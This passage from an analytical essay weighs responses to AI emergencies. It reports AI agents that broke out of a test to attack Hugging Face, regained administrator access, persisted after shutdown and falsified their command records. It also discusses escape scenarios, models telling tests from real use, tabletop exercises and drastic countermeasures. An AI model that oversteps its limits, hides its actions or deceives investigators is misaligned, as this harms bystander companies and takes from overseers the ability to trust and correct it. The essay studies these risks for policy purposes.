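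It was also hard to tell who was responsible. If some authority had tried to strike at the source of the Hugging Face attack on 16 July, it would probably have hit a bystander or nobody. The agents had been working through an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and an account belonging to a user of another service. The owners had done nothing except leave them unsecured. On 16 July, Hugging Face's investigators thought the attacker might be running a downloaded model. By 20 July they had also come across the name of an OpenAI server, but they announced no culprit.

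Stopping one model wouldn't have been enough. Two models took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and on 19 July agents running on a third model regained administrator access inside OpenAI using material that earlier agents had left behind.

OpenAI took a week to discover that it had the information Hugging Face needed, but unlike the captive who won't talk, it told Hugging Face the same day. WorkOS learned the truth because the researcher volunteered it. Both cases were solved when the responsible party came forward, which is a reason to be careful with threats, since a company that expected an airstrike or a raid on its servers would have been more hesitant to tell Hugging Face on 20 July.

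An obvious weakness of the arrangement is that the company that caused the emergency also ran most of the response and controlled the evidence. OpenAI chose which dates METR and Redwood could examine and could redact anything that wasn't already public. Three investigators spent six days in its offices and had to rely on AI tools, which they call often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They say they noted every redaction that was important to their conclusions, but admit that when they made judgment calls about wording, they had in mind that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. A commenter under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on LessWrong blames OpenAI for the terms and wants access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane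 crashes. METR has since called for independent root cause investigations, and concedes that a full one could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A full investigation would help prevent the next attack, but would be too slow to guide the response to the current one.

Standard computer security measures worked. Hugging Face and OpenAI replaced passwords and keys, rebuilt servers, fixed flaws and turned off a test. OpenAI could undo nearly all of its measures. For example, it moved the experimental model into restricted storage, so it could restore the model if it had blamed the wrong one. The harm was harder to undo completely, because Hugging Face could replace its credentials but couldn't retrieve its code. Hugging Face was lucky that the agents were looking for solutions to security tests. Constellation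 Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* reports that the only customer data they reached was in five datasets containing such solutions.

The record supports a stronger response than the one OpenAI chose, but not an irreversible one. A defender of drastic action could fairly point out that the ordinary remedies had already failed once, since OpenAI took its server offline on 5 July and agents were back on the internet by 8 July. But the responders failed because they had misunderstood the problem. They repaired a server when the trouble lay in what the agents had learned to do. Leaving the cyber tests off until somebody had read the message board would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI could have turned them back on at any time.

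This case also gives some idea of how hard a drastic act would be. OpenAI had the legal right, the passwords and good reason to shut down one family of its own models, but it did not find the last version until 29 July. A government or rival trying to disable those models would have had to find every copy without OpenAI's help.

There was also no single moment at which somebody had to choose. The people on call had a choice on 27 June, as did whoever restarted the tests on 7 July, and neither decision can have felt momentous. On 27 June the staff wrongly let some agents keep leaving each other notes rather than interrupt a test. OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signs could have led it to respond sooner. Critics of the ticking-bomb story mostly worry about officials who do too much on too little evidence, but they should also worry about officials who do too little, since nearly all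 the mistakes here were of that kind. Preparing for dramatic decisions may not make someone better at the routine ones, which come earlier and more often.

### What the record leaves out

None of these incidents threatened mass death. The agents at OpenAI were trying to pass a test, and the investigators found that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. An AI system that was trying to escape its makers, and was good at it, might not trip an alarm at the victim's company or leave its maker's server name in the logs. Ordinary remedies worked against agents that nobody had designed to resist them, which is weak evidence that they would work against a system that did resist. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get." If so, the next emergency may not resemble this one,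 and people who worry about extinction can reasonably say that code theft was never the danger they meant.

The record also contains only incidents that somebody detected. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 of the attackers' actions "that we were able to recover". Nobody knows how many others there were. The agents made thousands of failed attempts for every path that worked, and these failures helped expose the attack while also hiding the successes. An agent that failed less often would have been less noticeable. The company in Kennedy's story noticed its attackers only because they broke everything, and it might never have found out if they had just copied the data.

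Some of the agents tried to falsify the records that investigators depend on. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. These attempts were small and easy to spot, but the same technique used by more capable agents would be a serious problem for anyone who has to work out, during an emergency, what an AI system has done.

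For a related reason, Manifold's 70 days is probably too short. Its October count could include an incident that began on 1 September only if the company responsible disclosed it within 59 days. The count therefore misses the slowest disclosures of recent incidents, as well as all the incidents that companies have chosen not to disclose.

The record is also biased in the other direction, because a security team that notices a misbehaving agent within an hour and switches it off usually has no reason to tell anyone. OpenAI's repairs of 5 and 6 July would probably have stayed private if the agents hadn't attacked another company the following weekend. Published cases therefore make discovery look later, on average, than it is. If a government had secretly and justifiably sabotaged a dangerous AI project, that would be missing from the record too, but anyone who wants to rely on such a case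 will have to show that it happened.

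## What would a larger AI emergency look like to those responding?

Nobody has yet had to respond to an AI emergency that threatened thousands of lives. The closest substitute is an exercise in which officials respond to an invented one. Exercises are hypothetical too, but the players usually don't get the facts that a ticking-bomb story includes, so they have to give advice before they know who attacked them.

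### Twenty-six dead in Los Angeles

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times, each time with different players (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). In each two-hour session, the players acted as cabinet members advising the president, and a facilitator acted as the national security adviser.

In the first turn, somebody has attacked self-driving cars, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attacks. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

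The players' advice in the first turn depended mostly on whom they blamed. If China was behind the attack, it was an act of war, and they wanted to head off a Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were behind it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government can't easily mobilise against China and cooperate with it in the same week, so the players couldn't hedge.

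They looked instead for measures that would help regardless of who was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of the armed forces and critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But fear of another attack made them more willing to accept aggressive and disruptive action.

In all four sessions the players doubted that the United States could switch off large numbers of such machines and didn't know which to switch off first. In the second turn they wanted to counterattack but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In two sessions they argued about whether to encourage civilians to destroy suspect machines. Some thought the threat might require it, and others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment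 needed to end the crisis.

These results show what informed people ask for under pressure, but not whether it would work. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts rather than current or former officials. The second turn is also idealised in one respect, because the organisers tell the players that rogue agents are to blame. Real responders have to work that out themselves, and even OpenAI, which had the records, was slow to recognise that its own agents were behind the Hugging Face attack.

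*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ordinary crisis, played out in sessions of 15 to 20 senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional model funded by the players' own government, for large numbers of cyberattacks. Then a competitor releases an equally capable model that anyone can download, so pressuring FlowGPT's maker no longer solves the problem.

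The officials had not agreed in advance on a threshold for calling AI-enabled attacks a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. They had to rely on the developer's account of the risks. Acting against the developer also meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. In the ticking-bomb story, the police have no money invested in the bomber, so they don't face this last difficulty.

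### The most drastic options

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Michael Vermeer (2025), a co-author of the Robot Insurgency report, studies what a government could do if a rogue AI had spread around the world. He assumes that somebody has already established that the danger is likely, imminent and catastrophic, which in effect grants the ticking-bomb premises about the threat. He then asks whether the United States could stop the AI alone and at short notice.

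One option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse ruins electronics on the ground. The pulse can reach about 50,000 volts per metre, which would put 500 volts across an antenna one centimetre long. But a building with metal walls and no windows cuts the field tenfold, and large computing sites may be well shielded. The strongest part of the pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 warheads, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. The attack would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers. It could also hurt people more than the AI, since people would need electricity and telephones to keep fighting it.

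Vermeer is hardly more hopeful about shutting down the internet, because it has many redundant routes and hospitals, banks and governments need it. A specialised AI that hunts down the rogue one would do less collateral damage, but nobody has built one, and it might escape control itself. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable. The analysis is preliminary and leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. It is still a serious problem for the argument from emergency, because even if officials are right about the threat, they may have no drastic measure that works.

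Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates catastrophes in which people could regain control at extreme cost from those in which they couldn't regain it at all. He argues that the second possibility is a reason to invest now in systems that give an AI less to attack. The Robot Insurgency players reached a similar conclusion when they asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care. Backups such as manual control of the water supply would help a country even if it were wrong about who attacked it.

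### Who has to be told, and when

Before the European exercises, RAND researchers had found no agreement among governments or companies on the best warning signs of loss of control, or on when an incident should trigger an emergency response (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*).

People don't agree on what loss of control is, either. The RAND definition, from Somani and colleagues, is a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a worse situation, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. The attack on Hugging Face might count under the RAND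 definition but not under the Safety Report's, because OpenAI did regain control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI testing group Apollo Research, grades cases by severity and persistence as "Deviation", "Bounded" or "Strict" loss of control instead of using a single cut-off. Grades suit emergency planning better because responders can match a small deviation with a small response.

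Some AI developers are now legally required to report serious incidents. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, a first report is due within two days if a model is involved in serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious security breach. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit.

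These laws might not have changed much in July. California law counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. A separate clause on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls might apply to agents that falsified their records, but only if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The reporting deadlines also start when the company discovers the incident, and OpenAI told the public one day after discovering that it was responsible. A duty to report would help more in cases that companies would rather keep quiet. The Future Society, a policy organisation, points out that "reporting is not response", because no US federal plan sets out what happens after a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

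China has gone further in its written plans. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

Players in all four sessions of Robot Insurgency wanted a back channel to China to use against a rogue AI. In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the two governments agreed to create one. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House promises a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term for AI in general, "super intelligence", while the Chinese version says "AI incidents". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that a meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits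 Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent getting into websites in either country without permission. He thinks both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would produce many more messages than Chan's. That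 might help, because officials who exchange small alerts every month will know whom to call about a serious incident.

An alert also carries a risk for the sender. A government that admits one of its companies has lost control of a powerful model reveals how powerful the model is. Under the deterrence Hendrycks and colleagues describe, a rival could treat this as a reason to sabotage the company. The channel will work better if the two governments agree beforehand not to use warnings as grounds for sabotage, though neither could be sure the other would keep the promise.

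### Five missiles

A false alarm from the Cold War is the classic precedent for an ambiguous warning under time pressure. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, monitoring data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Three weeks earlier, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and relations with Washington were very bad. Petrov had minutes to report to his superiors, and he told them that the system had malfunctioned.

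Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alarm. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, since five would only invite retaliation. He knew the satellite system was new and didn't fully trust it. Ground radar, which worked independently of the satellites, showed nothing, although it couldn't have detected missiles until some minutes after launch. He later told the BBC that he had never been absolutely sure the alarm was false. Investigators found that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered it. His superiors reprimanded him for not keeping his log.

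Petrov decided only what to report, and other people would have had to make further decisions before launching any missile. The Soviet Union also had missiles on submarines, so it could still have retaliated if he had been wrong.

An official facing an AI alarm would be in a worse position than Petrov. He knew roughly what a nuclear attack would look like, so a warning of only five missiles looked wrong to him. Nobody knows what the start of an AI catastrophe looks like, and one might begin with a few small oddities. Petrov could also check the warning against radar, but an AI that can alter its own records may also alter the evidence investigators would use to check them. Waiting may be more dangerous too, because an AI could use the time to copy itself. People hold Petrov up as an example of good judgment because he was right, and they would not have done so if the warning had been real.

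Companies can create the missing independent check by measuring electricity use and network traffic with equipment that no AI agent can reach, then comparing the measurements with the agents' own records. They may need this check often, since RAND (2026) warns that damaging AI incidents may become "a persistent feature of the environment". A duty officer who gets a false alarm every week will be tempted to assume that the latest one is false too.

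### A constructed example: five days at an AI company

The following case is invented, including all its numbers. A company has begun using a new model for much of its internal work.

On Monday an engineer notices that one group of servers has used about 3% more computing time than its scheduled jobs needed. On Tuesday a colleague finds that the command records on some machines don't match what the machines did. On Thursday a cloud provider in another country asks why an employee's account has been renting servers there at night. The employee says she didn't rent them.

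The security staff consider four explanations and estimate how likely each is.

| Explanation | Monday | Tuesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault or bad bookkeeping | 75% | 33% | 4% |
| A human intruder, such as a thief, spy or disloyal employee | 15% | 39% | 71% |
| Agents breaking rules to finish an ordinary task | 9% | 24% | 14% |
| A model trying to get beyond the company's reach | 1% | 4% | 11% |

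To update the estimates, they ask how probable the new evidence would be under each explanation. They think false records would turn up 5% of the time with a fault, 30% with an intruder, 30% with rule-breaking agents and 50% with an escaping model. They multiply each of Monday's figures by the matching percentage and scale the results to add up to 100%. For the rented servers they use 2%, 30%, 10% and 40%, in the same order.

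By Thursday an escape is about eleven times as likely as it was on Monday, but still far less likely than a burglary, because burglars also steal passwords and falsify records. A minister who ordered an attack on the foreign servers on Thursday would have an 89% chance of being wrong about the cause. The attack would also destroy the best evidence of what happened.

The available responses run from the easiest to undo to the hardest:

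| Response | If the alarm is false | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the records with independent power and network meters | Nothing to undo | Any engineer on duty |
| Pause the agents and cancel their passwords | Restart within hours, with some work lost | The head of security, alone |
| Freeze the rented servers and copy their contents | The provider releases them | The provider, at the company's request |
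| Suspend the model everywhere and store it offline | Restart within days | The chief executive, or the board if she refuses |
| Warn the authorities, other companies and foreign governments | Nobody can withdraw a warning completely, but a correction helps | The company warns its own government, which warns others |
| Order every cloud provider to find and cut off copies | Service returns, but some customers' losses don't | A minister, for three days unless a court extends the order |
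| Destroy data centres | Permanent | The head of government, with the legislature's consent and after warning the host country |

One person can quickly order a minor, reversible measure, such as pausing the agents, but a permanent one, such as bombing a building, needs several people to agree. This is meant to prevent both delays in taking simple precautions and irreversible action by a single frightened official.

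A company could also work out when to pause. Suppose that suspending the model costs $20 million a day. On Monday, counting only the 1% chance of an escape, pausing is worthwhile if one more day would let an escaped model do more than $2 billion of damage. By Thursday that threshold has fallen to about $180 million. The company should probably pause sooner than this calculation implies, since a pause would also stop agents that are breaking rules and might hinder an intruder.

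On Friday the provider's engineers examine the frozen servers and find the company's model running there, with no sign that any person has logged in. The staff think there was a 60% chance of finding this if the model had escaped, and a 5% chance if the cause was an intruder or agents finishing a task. The finding raises the chance of an escape to about 60%. It isn't higher because a careful spy could have erased the traces of a login. The company should certainly warn the government now, and the minister has a good case for ordering a search. Nobody has a good case for destroying anything, because the known copies are frozen and missiles can't hit copies that nobody has found.

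Someone could choose numbers that make escape the most likely explanation by Tuesday. The early measures would still be the same, since they help against nearly every explanation. The example assumes that the company has five days, that the cloud provider cooperates and that the model does not hide perfectly.

### Harm with no deadline

An AI catastrophe might also develop too slowly for anyone to declare an emergency. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, in which an abrupt event destroys humanity or permanently cripples it, from accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until some shock makes it collapse.

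Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, uses banks to explain the difference. A financial crisis builds over many years as banks hold less cash in reserve, not because a single powerful bank causes it on purpose. While most banks are sound, one that runs short can borrow from the others, so its difficulty doesn't lead to stricter rules. When reserves fall low enough, a shock that the system would once have absorbed can bring it down. If AI weakens institutions in this way, small accidents may give no useful warning, because the system survives them. Vredenburgh suggests something like the stress tests that central banks now use, which show how a bank would cope with a shock before one comes.

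The same slow accumulation makes it hard to apply the precautionary principle, the rule that one should avoid options with a suitable chance of very serious harm. Vredenburgh, drawing on the philosopher Johanna Thoma, argues that the answer depends on how many choices one considers together. Suppose that each of 200 decisions to deploy an AI system adds an independent 0.05% chance of catastrophe. No single decision looks reckless, but together they create a risk of

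$$1 - 0.9995^{200} \approx 0.095$$

or nearly 10%. The principle would permit every decision separately and forbid all of them together, and it doesn't tell officials which way to count.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, describes a slow loss of human influence that could happen without a rogue AI. They argue that economies and states have served people partly because they needed people as workers, customers, soldiers and taxpayers. If AI fills those roles, that need weakens. A government that raises most of its money from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is often true of governments with large oil revenues. The effects reinforce one another, because people who have lost economic importance find it harder to win political fights about the economy.

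Oil wealth doesn't always have this effect. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Citizens who expect the change can also write protections into law while they still have influence, so the argument supports early reform more than despair.

Slow harm fits the ticking-bomb story badly. There is no captive and no hour at which the bomb goes off, and ending the harm would mean changing tax law, labour law and the way governments buy software. There is still an argument for haste. If people lose a little of their power to correct things every year, there may be a last year in which correction is possible, and nobody will know which one it is. This is a good reason to start reforms early but a poor reason for a drastic act such as melting chips, since once people made more chips, governments would still not know how to keep their citizens important.

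### Seen too early or too late

Anyone who cites an emergency to justify a drastic act seems to face a dilemma. If the danger is visible early, there is time for inspections, laws and shutdowns, so the drastic act isn't a last resort. If a capable AI hides the danger until the end, nobody has good enough evidence to act on. A drastic act can be justified only between these cases, when people know enough and ordinary measures would take too long.

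In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred find a similar gap when they discuss accidents as warnings. They argue that people who profit from AI will call a small accident a fixable fault, while after a nearly fatal one it may be too late. A useful warning has to fall between these extremes, and they add that there may be no such warning. Yudkowsky has argued that there is no fire alarm for dangerous AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough not to need to.

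The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne suggest that, because visible harm is needed to win support for a ban, it might be better to let some AI accidents happen and use them for that purpose. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of an uncertain future benefit. Vredenburgh objects that a regulator who allowed accidents for this purpose would be using the victims as mere means. The same objection has long been made to torturing one person for the good of many, though the victims of an accident would be innocent. Sterri and Skjelbred propose relying instead on anger at rapid job losses, which no company can dismiss as a glitch. They admit that this has a similar problem, because it may mean letting automation hurt people or even speeding up automation.

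How wide the gap is depends on three lengths of time. Call $W$ the time between convincing evidence of the danger and the moment when nothing can stop it. Call $d$ the time that ordinary measures need, and $a$ the time that a drastic act needs. The drastic act can be both timely and necessary only if

$$a < W < d$$

Nobody knows $W$. Suppose it lies between an hour and ten years, with every tenfold range equally likely, so that one to ten days is as likely as ten to a hundred. Suppose also that the drastic act takes a day. If ordinary measures take a year, the chance that $W$ falls in the gap between them is about 52%. If a government has prepared well enough to take those measures within a week, the chance falls to about 17%. The assumption about $W$ is crude, but the comparison shows that the size of the gap depends partly on governments. Inspections, rehearsed shutdowns and a working channel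 to Beijing all reduce $d$.

People who expect very fast progress have a good case that $W$ could be short. If Lifland and colleagues are right and AI soon does most of the research, a model that looked harmless in March could have a dangerous successor in April, and a warning about the old model would be out of date before a ministry read it. The first convincing evidence will also usually be inside a company. Outsiders see less and have heard false alarms before, so they might need a month to believe evidence that the company's engineers might believe in a day.

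The 2026 International AI Safety Report judges that current systems lack the capabilities for the kind of loss of control it describes. But it finds that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which could allow dangerous abilities to go unnoticed. A model that hid its aims well might reveal them only through one late mistake, leaving responders with good evidence but very little time to act.

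On the other hand, a model probably has to hide things badly before it can hide them well. The agents of 2026, with their message board and crudely falsified records, were not good at it. If their successors improve gradually, people will see many clumsy attempts first. The usual reply is that developers train models not to repeat any misbehavior they catch. This training may remove the tendency to deceive, or only the deception that people notice, and researchers can't yet reliably tell which. If it removes only the noticed deception, there will probably be fewer warnings as models improve, even if the danger is growing. The disagreement about $W$ depends largely on this question, and a company could make some progress on it by checking whether models trained this way still deceive people in situations the training didn't cover.

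Even having little time to respond doesn't automatically make a drastic act the best choice. If the dangerous model is still on its developer's machines, the developer can switch it off, which is quick and reversible. If the model has already spread around the world, Vermeer's analysis suggests that the drastic acts now available would probably fail. That leaves the case where the model is in one known place and whoever controls it refuses to shut it down.

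The case for force would be strongest if a government under pressure from a rival carried on after an alarming test result, because it decided that the result was a trick or that it would lose more by stopping. Other governments would then have perhaps a week to judge evidence they couldn't fully check. They could share the evidence, demand an inspection, cut the site's outside connections and threaten a strike before carrying one out. If they had arranged inspections beforehand, they would at least know what the site contained.
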